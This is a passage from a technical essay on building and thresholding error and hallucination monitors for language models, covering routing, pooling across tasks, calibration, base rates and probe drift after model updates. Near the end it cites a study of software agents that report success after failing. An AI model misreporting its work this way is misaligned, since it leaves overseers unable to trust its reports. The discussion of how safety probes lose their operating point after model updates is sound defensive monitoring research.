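A misrouted output still receives a score that looks normal. If a router sends a trivia answer to the code monitor in the six-task example, the monitor applies a slope of −0.10 instead of 1.20, so it scores a highly uncertain answer as slightly safer than a certain one. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe trained on maths had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on school science questions, while probes trained on those questions reached 0.63 to 0.69.

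The variance estimates indicate how accurate a router has to be. With 1,000 labels per task, the slope from the correct task has an expected squared error of 0.01. A slope from a randomly chosen other task has an error of 2 × 0.217 + 0.01, or 0.444, and the average slope has an error of about 0.18 on a task that helped to form it. Routing therefore beats the average as long as fewer than about 40% of outputs go to the wrong monitor. If τ² were 0.01, even a perfect router would gain nothing. The 40% threshold assumes that mistakes fall on tasks at random. Confusing trivia with science does little harm compared with confusing trivia with code.

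*ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, 2026) uses routing for a related purpose, to choose which of five language models should answer a question. A classifier that needs little compute predicts from the question's words which of four benchmarks it comes from. The system then uses a probe's scores for the maths and code benchmarks and token probabilities for the other two. The chosen models answered 67.8% of questions correctly, against 65.0% with the best single signal. These percentages fit a test of 323 questions, which would make the gain nine answers. Benchmarks are also easier to tell apart than users' requests, so this is weak evidence that routing would help a monitor.

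A soft router avoids committing to one monitor. In Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), *FLaG*, the groups come from the data instead of from task names. The detector compares each answer's features with a learned prototype for every group and turns the similarities into weights π that sum to 1. Each group *g* has its own linear score *s*, where higher means more truthful, and the final score is

ln Σ π_g exp(*s*_g).

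Ye and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on several benchmarks, and good transfer to other datasets and models. However, the formula favours the group that gives the highest score. Suppose the right group scores a wrong answer at −2 and has 80% of the weight, while an unsuitable group scores it at 2 and has 20%. The final score is 0.46, above the cut-off of zero, so the monitor misses the error. Training may produce group scores that make such cases rare.

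*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) combines two probes by taking a weighted average of their probabilities, with the weights set by a third probe. One of the two specialises in answers whose error signal depends on the question, and the other in answers that contain the signal themselves. With the same scores and weights as above, this method would give the answer a 27% chance of being true and still flag it. A developer who expects routing mistakes may therefore prefer this weighted average.

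### Combining several signals with few labels

Developers can also keep the number of inputs low by training on existing uncertainty scores. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) combines up to 17 such scores, including token probabilities, disagreement between samples and the model's rating of its own answer. It tests four language models on nine datasets of maths, factual questions, reading, code and long answers. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on the short-answer datasets, with the combination trained on 700 labels.

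| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best single score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, combination | GPT-4o, best single score | GPT-4o, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.824 | 0.882 | 0.839 | 0.853 |
| OpenR1-Math | 0.832 | 0.898 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| DROP (reading) | 0.687 | 0.740 | 0.715 | 0.767 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.737 | 0.771 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.845 | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.874 |

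The combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and gains appeared with as few as 100 labels. Logistic regression often levelled off at 100 to 200 labels. Chauhan and colleagues picked the best single score using the test data, which favours the single score, but they also report only the best of four ways of combining the scores, which favours the combination. A developer who had to choose one way of combining them in advance might see somewhat smaller gains.

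Their transfer results support grouped monitors. They trained a combination of scores on one maths dataset and tested it on the other, and did the same for facts, code and long answers. AUROC fell by at most 0.03, and the transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 settings. They did not test transfer from maths to facts or from one language model to another. They also did not train a monitor on all domains at once, so their results can't show whether a grouped monitor beats a fully pooled one.

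An earlier study by two members of the team, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025), has the same gap. It introduced uqlm, a software package that uses the user's own graded answers to tune a weighted average of scores. The tuned average had a higher AUROC than any of its components in 18 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The best single score was a measure of disagreement in 11 combinations, a judgement by a language model in 8 and a token probability in 5. Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that users should tune the monitor to each use. This is plausible because the best score varied, but the study did not test it directly by comparing the tuned weights with a single set shared by all six datasets.

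The weights in uqlm can't be negative, so the average can ignore a reversed signal but cannot flip it. When there are few labels, this keeps the average from flipping a signal that only looks reversed by chance, but it also wastes a signal that really does reverse. The weighted average is also less flexible than a random forest. Chauhan and colleagues found that on OpenR1-Math it levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.86, while a random forest reached 0.90 for both Gemini models.

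*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) presents a method that combines scores without learning weights. It compares each new prompt's scores with those of about 1,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. If only 4 of 1,000 such prompts have an uncertainty score at least as high as the new one, the new score's *p*-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 1,000), or 0.005. The method raises an alarm if one *p*-value is extremely low or several are fairly low. With five scores, a target false-alarm rate of 10% and no extra safety margin, one *p*-value below 0.009 triggers an alarm, as do five below 0.044.

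This method suits tasks with few errors because it needs labels only for correct outputs. But it detects only unusually high uncertainty, so it would miss errors the model repeats with confidence. When Li and colleagues mixed calibration prompts from two question-answering datasets, performance on each changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. However, their main measure, AUROC, would barely change even if mixing altered how often each task triggers an alarm. For example, a 10% false-alarm rate over an even mix of two tasks could be 20% on one and zero on the other.

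### Running a meta-analysis of the choice itself

A developer can also apply meta-analysis directly to the difference between two monitors. Davis (2026), in *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram*, did this for classifiers that use brain recordings to predict whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. Davis compared six standard classifiers with Bayesian versions of them on 20 datasets and combined the six differences in each dataset into one effect. The meta-analysis, which used REML and the Hartung–Knapp method, therefore had 20 studies instead of 120 dependent ones.

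The average difference in AUROC was −0.0002, with a prediction interval of −0.0049 to 0.0044, so the Bayesian versions are unlikely to change the ranking much on a similar dataset. Calibration improved slightly on average, but the prediction interval included zero, and the improvement was no longer statistically significant in 11 of the 20 analyses that each left out one dataset. All of Davis's classifiers pool every person in the training data, and Davis names partial pooling as the next step. The study is therefore a precedent for the method of comparison but offers no evidence on how much to pool.

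For monitors, the effect would be the AUROC of a monitor trained on a task's own labels minus that of a pooled monitor that has never seen the task. In a rough calculation from Ha and Vo's six datasets, the average advantage of own labels for Mistral was 0.11, with a prediction interval of −0.14 to 0.36 if sampling noise is negligible. Labels for a seventh dataset could bring a large gain or none, and six datasets are too few to narrow that range.

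### A decision table

The table below combines these calculations and studies, but nobody has validated it as a rule. A developer could test it by holding out some labelled tasks, following the table for each and checking whether another choice would have done better. "Break-even" is the number of labels at which a monitor trained on the task's own data starts to outperform the pooled monitor. For a probe, the developer should measure this number directly.

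In the six-task example, separate slopes suit the known tasks because the prediction interval includes negative slopes and each task has 1,000 labels. Partial pooling would give nearly the same slopes. For a seventh task with 40 labels, partial pooling is the better choice. If the seventh task has no labels, the signal can't be trusted unless the short-answer grouping is confirmed on new data.

| Prediction interval for a new task | Signs of the effects | Held-out results | Labels for the task | Task known at run time? | Choice |
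|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely above the smallest useful effect | All the same | Close to a monitor trained on the task | Few or none | Not necessary | One monitor |
| Narrow for the slope, wide for the intercept | All the same | Good ranking, poor calibration | Enough to estimate the intercept | Yes | One monitor, recalibrated for each task |
| Wide overall, narrow within groups chosen in advance | The same within each group | Good if other tasks from the group stay in training | Some in every group | At least the group | One monitor per group |
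| Wide, mostly above zero | No clear reversal | Moderate loss | Below or near break-even | Yes | Partial pooling |
| Includes zero | Clear reversals | Poor, though a monitor trained on the task works | Well above break-even | Yes | Separate monitors |
| Includes zero | Clear reversals | Poor, though a monitor trained on the task works | Well above break-even for the known tasks | No | A router, tested with its own mistakes included, and human review of unfamiliar inputs |
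| Includes zero | Reversed or undecided | Near chance | Few or none | Either | Another signal, or human review until labels exist |
| Very wide because there are few tasks | Undecided | Different for every task | Any number | Either | Partial pooling for now where labels exist, and labels from more tasks |

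## Setting thresholds and running one detector across tasks

A monitor can have the same high AUROC on every task and still behave very differently across them when the operator applies a single threshold.

### The same threshold in different tasks

Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of wrong answers follow the same curve shifted up by 2. Longer answers in some tasks move both curves up by 0.5, and shorter answers in others move both down by 0.5. The operator picks one threshold that flags 10% of right answers in an average task.

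| Usual score in the task | AUROC | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Correct alarms if 5% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 below average | 0.92 | 59% | 4% | 45% |
| Average | 0.92 | 76% | 10% | 29% |
| 0.5 above average | 0.92 | 89% | 22% | 18% |

Alarms are also less trustworthy in tasks with lower base rates. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. For a base rate *r*, a detector that catches a share *D* of wrong answers and flags a share *F* of right ones has

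precision = *rD* / (*rD* + (1 − *r*)*F*).

A detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers has a precision of 77% when 30% of answers are wrong, but only 30% when 5% are wrong.

Real base rates can be lower still. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models spot faulty references in bibliographies, then calculated precision for a realistic case in which 2% of references are faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best precision of the independent checkers, at 16%, but caught only 48% of the faulty references. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% but flagged 16% of the valid ones, so its precision would be about 10%. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught almost as many but flagged 70% of the valid references, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

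Detection can still be useful at a low base rate if false alarms are rare enough. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 authentic peer reviews with 20 known hallucinations. A fine-tuned Qwen3 32B caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 252 other reviews, a precision of 7%. Claude Opus 4.7, given only a prompt, caught 17 and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the other reviews, or about three. With so few hallucinations, the difference in the number caught could easily be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms is too large for that.

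### Moving a threshold to another dataset

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds for 19 uncertainty signals carry over from one dataset to another. For each target recall (the share of wrong answers caught) from 0 to 100%, they chose a threshold that met the target on 500 labelled answers, then recorded how far recall was from the target on 1,000 others. The average recall error is the average of these gaps. A threshold that always flagged everything, or nothing, would score 0.50.

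The table gives the results for five signals on Llama 3 8B. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Signal | TriviaQA, threshold from TriviaQA | TriviaQA, threshold from Natural Questions | TriviaQA, threshold from GSM8K | GSM8K, threshold from TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| Length-adjusted answer probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.102 |
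| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.260 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.216 |
| Hidden-state probe (SAPLMA) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 | 0.115 |

An operator who used a P(True) threshold set on maths to catch 80% of trivia errors might catch little more than half. The scores of wrong answers must differ in level or spread between the two datasets, because recall depends only on wrong answers and base rates therefore can't explain the gap. Thresholds on stated confidence miss their recall targets even on the dataset they were set on, probably because models use only a few round numbers, so many targets have no matching threshold.

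One trained signal, LARS, did worst. For GPT-4o-mini on maths, its error was 0.025 with a threshold set on maths and 0.395 with one set on trivia. Bakman and colleagues name only three signals whose error stayed low throughout: semantic entropy, a weighted answer probability called MARS, and eccentricity, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread. In their tables, a variant of eccentricity also stayed below 0.10 everywhere. The average recall error does not measure false alarms, so even these four signals could flag far more right answers on a new dataset than on the one used to set the threshold.

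*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measured false alarms for a detector that judges whether a model complied with a request, rather than whether it was correct. The AUROC was at least 0.79 for every pairing of a training domain with a test domain. Thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in the others. In the worst 5% of pairings, however, the rate was at least 26%, so the median alone would hide how badly some thresholds transferred.

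### Grounding Probes on three tasks and six models

*Grounding Probes* gives unusually detailed results for one detector at one threshold. A separate language model, the observer, reads the source documents, the question and the finished answer. A logistic regression on the observer's middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer's tokens, estimates the probability that the answer contains something the documents do not support. The researchers trained it on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth and tested it on 2,700 more, split equally among RAGTruth's three tasks and among the six models that wrote the answers.

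With the largest observer, the AUROC was 0.894 when the answers from all tasks were merged, but the average of the separate task AUROCs was 0.859 (0.880 for business descriptions, 0.858 for questions and 0.838 for summaries). The merged figure is higher because the share of hallucinated answers ranges from 18% to 64% across tasks.

Results that depend on the score's scale varied more. Calibration error was between 0.07 and 0.09 on the merged answers, depending on the observer, but as high as 0.121 on a single task. At a threshold of 0.5, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.763 overall. It fell to about 0.40 on answers by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, only 9% to 10% of which were hallucinated. The probe still ranked those answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82.

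The base rate probably explains most of the fall in F1. Suppose the probe catches 80% of hallucinated answers at this threshold. An overall F1 of 0.763 would then mean it also flags about 16% of sound answers. With the same two rates, F1 would drop to about 0.50 if only 10% of answers were hallucinated. Weaker separation or a shift in the scores would have to explain the rest.

The probe's probabilities are also based on a hallucination rate of 50%, because the researchers gave hallucinated and sound answers equal total weight during training. The true rate for GPT-4 was 9.3%. If nothing else differs, a score at the threshold of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a 9.3% chance of hallucination, and the probe flags many answers that are very likely sound. The researchers warn that an operator with a different base rate must set a new threshold.

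They also tried two ways of combining the probe with a detector that marks unsupported passages. Averaging the two scores raised the merged AUROC to 0.924, but F1 for the two GPT models remained below 0.58. Using the probe's score only when the other detector's score was uncertain gave a higher AUROC than the other detector alone, but the best possible F1 was 0.026 to 0.042 lower, because the two scores were on different scales and no single threshold suited both. A developer who routes outputs to separate monitors has the same problem and needs to calibrate the monitors' scores to a common scale before applying one threshold.

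### Remedies and their label costs

The table lists four ways to adapt a monitor to a task the operator can identify, and one for inputs from unknown tasks.

| Remedy | Labels needed in the task | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated intercept | About 200 random outputs, more if errors are rare | The average predicted risk |
| Task threshold for false alarms | 100 to 400 correct outputs | The share of correct outputs flagged |
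| Task threshold for recall | About 100 errors | The share of errors caught |
| Fixed share sent to review | None | The reviewer's workload |
| Review of unrecognised tasks | None in advance | Reliance on untested scores |

If two tasks differ only in base rate, the developer can recalibrate by adding the difference in log-odds to every score. Going from a base rate of 30% to 5% means subtracting 2.10, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 11%. The developer needs the labels to estimate the new rate. Ten errors among 200 random outputs give an estimate of 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. If the usual score also differs, the developer should fit the intercept to the labelled scores instead. Either way, the average predicted risk will match the task's error rate, but individual predictions can still be too extreme if the slope is wrong.

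Once the probabilities are well calibrated, the same cut-off can work for every task where errors are equally harmful. If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to do a review, and reviewers find the errors in the outputs they check, it is worth reviewing any output with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

A task-specific threshold controls the detector's error rates directly, and for an accurate model, setting it to meet a false-alarm target takes far fewer labels than setting it to meet a recall target. A false-alarm rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points when estimated from 100 correct outputs, and 1.5 points when estimated from 400. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the developer has to label only about 105 to find 100 correct ones. A recall of 80% has a standard error of 4 points when estimated from 100 errors, but finding 100 errors takes about 2,000 labels.

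An operator can send a fixed share of outputs to review, starting with the highest scores, without needing any labels. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on software agents that may report success after failing. Reviewing the top 10% of runs caught 72% of these false successes, and half of the reviewed runs were false successes. This implies that about 7% of all runs were false successes, which suits a 10% share. Reviewing 10% would catch at most a quarter of the errors on a task where 40% of outputs were wrong, and if only 1% were wrong, at least nine in ten reviews would find nothing. If all tasks share a single quota, tasks with high scores can use it up, so the operator may want to reserve a minimum share for each task.

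The safest fallback for inputs from unknown tasks is to send them all to a reviewer, whose verdicts then become the first labels for a new task. This takes reviewing time, and it fails if the software misclassifies an unfamiliar input as familiar.

### Promises about the average and about the next task

If a new task has no labels and the operator can't review everything, the threshold has to come from other tasks. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee for data from several environments (here, tasks). Applied to false alarms, the weaker guarantee is that the rate will be at most 10% on average over new tasks. The stronger one is that, with 90% probability, the rate in the next task will be at most 10%.

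The difference is large in the earlier bell-curve example if the usual score varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold that produces an average false-alarm rate of 10% produces a higher rate in 38% of tasks, and in one task out of ten it flags at least 21% of right answers. To keep the rate at or below 10% in nine tasks out of ten, the operator has to raise the threshold by about 0.5, which reduces the share of errors caught in an average task from 71% to 53%.

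Duchi and colleagues also provide methods that don't assume bell curves. To adapt one of them, a developer trains the monitor on some tasks and, in each of the *m* others, finds the threshold that flags 10% of right answers. For the stronger guarantee, the operator ranks these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position 0.9(*m* + 1), rounded up. That is the 19th with 20 tasks, but with six tasks it would be the seventh, and there are only six thresholds. A 90% guarantee therefore requires at least nine tasks, and a 95% guarantee at least 19, however many outputs the developer labels in each. With six tasks, even the highest threshold gives a guarantee of only 6/7, or 86%.

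The two guarantees are related much as the interval for the average is related to the prediction interval. In the six-task example, the average slope was clearly positive, but the next task's slope could be negative. A developer can run the same meta-analysis on false-alarm rates, using the logit of each task's rate at the frozen threshold as the effect size. If the average logit corresponds to a rate of 10% and τ is 0.7, the prediction interval runs from about 3% to 30%, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

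Both approaches assume that the new task is exchangeable with the old ones, and neither guarantees coverage on the worst possible task. Duchi and colleagues show that no method can guarantee coverage in each particular environment without further assumptions. A developer can report the detector's results on the worst labelled task, but results on a future task may be worse.

A few labels from the new task allow narrower predictions while keeping the guarantee. Duchi and colleagues narrow their predictions using limited information from the new environment, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers predictions made after the first few observations in a new group. The 2026 paper assumes that the number of observations in a group is unrelated to how the group behaves. A developer who labels more outputs in tasks that draw complaints would violate this assumption.

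### When the traffic changes

Overall precision can fall when the mix of tasks changes, even if the monitor works as well as before on each task. Suppose a detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of correct answers covers two tasks, one with 30% errors and one with 5%. If each task supplies half of the outputs, 63% of alarms are correct. If the task with 5% errors grows to 90% of the outputs, only 39% are. Changing the threshold for all tasks would be the wrong response, since nothing has changed within either task. Keeping separate records for each task makes the cause obvious.

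The inputs within a task can change too. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of valid references in Kim and colleagues' main test, where almost all the papers dated from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 76% for papers from 2024 and 2025, because models tend to treat an unfamiliar title as an invented one. A citation checker with a fixed threshold would raise more false alarms every year as authors cite newer work.

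### When the model changes

A hidden-state probe depends on the exact model it reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four safety-related properties, such as harmful requests and private data, then altered the two models they read. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, and in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning. Duan recommends rechecking a probe after any fine-tuning.

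Checking AUROC alone is not enough, because the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can rise sharply while AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested probes that flag harmful prompts, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless ones. They kept the probes and thresholds fixed and replaced the models with updated public versions. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058 in any comparison. Choosing a new threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target without new labels.

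An error monitor can't always use this repair. A harmless prompt stays harmless when the model changes, but a new model produces new answers, and the old labels don't show whether these are correct, so the developer has to label new answers. If the monitor uses a separate observer and only the observer changes, the developer can rescore the stored answers and keep their labels.

A hosted model may also change without announcement. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 through a hosted service in May 2026 and again in September. The share of valid references wrongly flagged rose from 7.2% to 15.4% for Opus and from 12.7% to 16.1% for Sonnet. An operator can catch such drift by scoring a fixed set of labelled outputs every week.

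An observer avoids some of these problems because the monitor can stay the same when the main model is replaced. In *Grounding Probes*, leaving one of the six answer-writing models out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found similar results for invented names, dates and citations in long texts. They trained a detector on each of five language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and had it read text by the other four. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the detector's result on its own model's text. Detectors built on larger models did better, and text by smaller models was easier to check. For one model, training the detector on another model's text worked almost as well as training it on the model's own.

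In these results, a detector running on one model checks text written by another, which requires an extra pass through the observing model for every answer. The results don't show that the detector would work inside the model that wrote the text, or that a threshold would carry over. A single automated annotator, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, labelled all the text, so part of the apparent transfer could come from its consistent mistakes. On long texts, the best detectors caught about 70% of invented items at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which Obeso and colleagues consider too unreliable for production. At those rates, if 5% of items were invented, only about 27% of alarms would be correct.

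Other researchers have moved the probe itself into a new model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes inputs by their similarity to a set of reference texts, which gives different models a common scale. A probe developed on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance, but even the smaller model's own probe reached only 0.682. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) uses unlabelled text to move probes between models. Averaging probes from several models closed 38% to 46% of the remaining performance gaps. Such methods could give an operator a usable ranking on the first day after an upgrade, but the operator would still have to reset the threshold.

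### What to log and when to re-estimate τ²

For every output, the operator should record the raw score, the threshold in use, the task and how the software identified it, the versions of the model, prompt and monitor, and the numerical precision. *Grounding Probes* reports that accidentally training and running a probe at different precisions lowered its AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

Reviewers' verdicts on alarms can be used to calculate precision but not to count missed errors, so the operator also needs to label a random sample of the outputs that raised no alarm. With a 5% base rate and a detector that catches 80% of errors, only about 1.2% of those outputs are wrong, so 500 labels would find only about six errors.

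τ² needs a new estimate when the model is replaced or a batch of new tasks is labelled, especially if the original analysis had fewer than 20 tasks. A shift in traffic doesn't require one, because the analysis describes a typical task rather than a typical output.

The old 95% prediction interval also provides a check, because only about one new task in 20 should fall outside it by chance. If the interval is accurate, the probability that three or more of the first ten fall outside it is about 1%. Three would therefore be good evidence that the new tasks differ from the old ones or that the first estimate of τ² was too low. An estimate that was too low would be quite likely if the interval came from only six tasks.

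### What a claim of general-purpose detection should include

A single average, or an AUROC on merged data, does not show that a detector works across tasks. Calibration error can also mislead. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which scores with no meaningful relation to correctness had a lower calibration error than scores clearly related to it. The paper recommends showing calibration plots alongside any summary statistic.

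*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector, has a useful way to report thresholds. It applies one threshold to every dataset, calculates the threshold each dataset would have needed for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and reports how widely these differ. A published claim about error detection could include the same figure, together with:

- the number of outputs and errors in each task, and who or what labelled them
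- the AUROC in each task with its interval, including any value below 0.5
- the recall and false-alarm rate in each task at one frozen threshold, and the precision at a realistic base rate
- a calibration plot for each task, or the intercept and slope
- the average effect, τ and the prediction interval, with the number of tasks behind them
- results on kinds of task that were absent from training, with the worst one named
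- the versions of the language model and the detector, and the dates of the tests.

As of December 2026, no operator appears to have published results like these for a deployed monitor. Müller and colleagues note that popular products do not include uncertainty estimates. The machine-learning conference ICLR used an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations. According to Kim and colleagues, ICLR reported a significant false-positive rate, but the checker covered only one task. Shire and Kim mention that Google uses probes in Gemini, but these are meant to detect misuse, not wrong answers.
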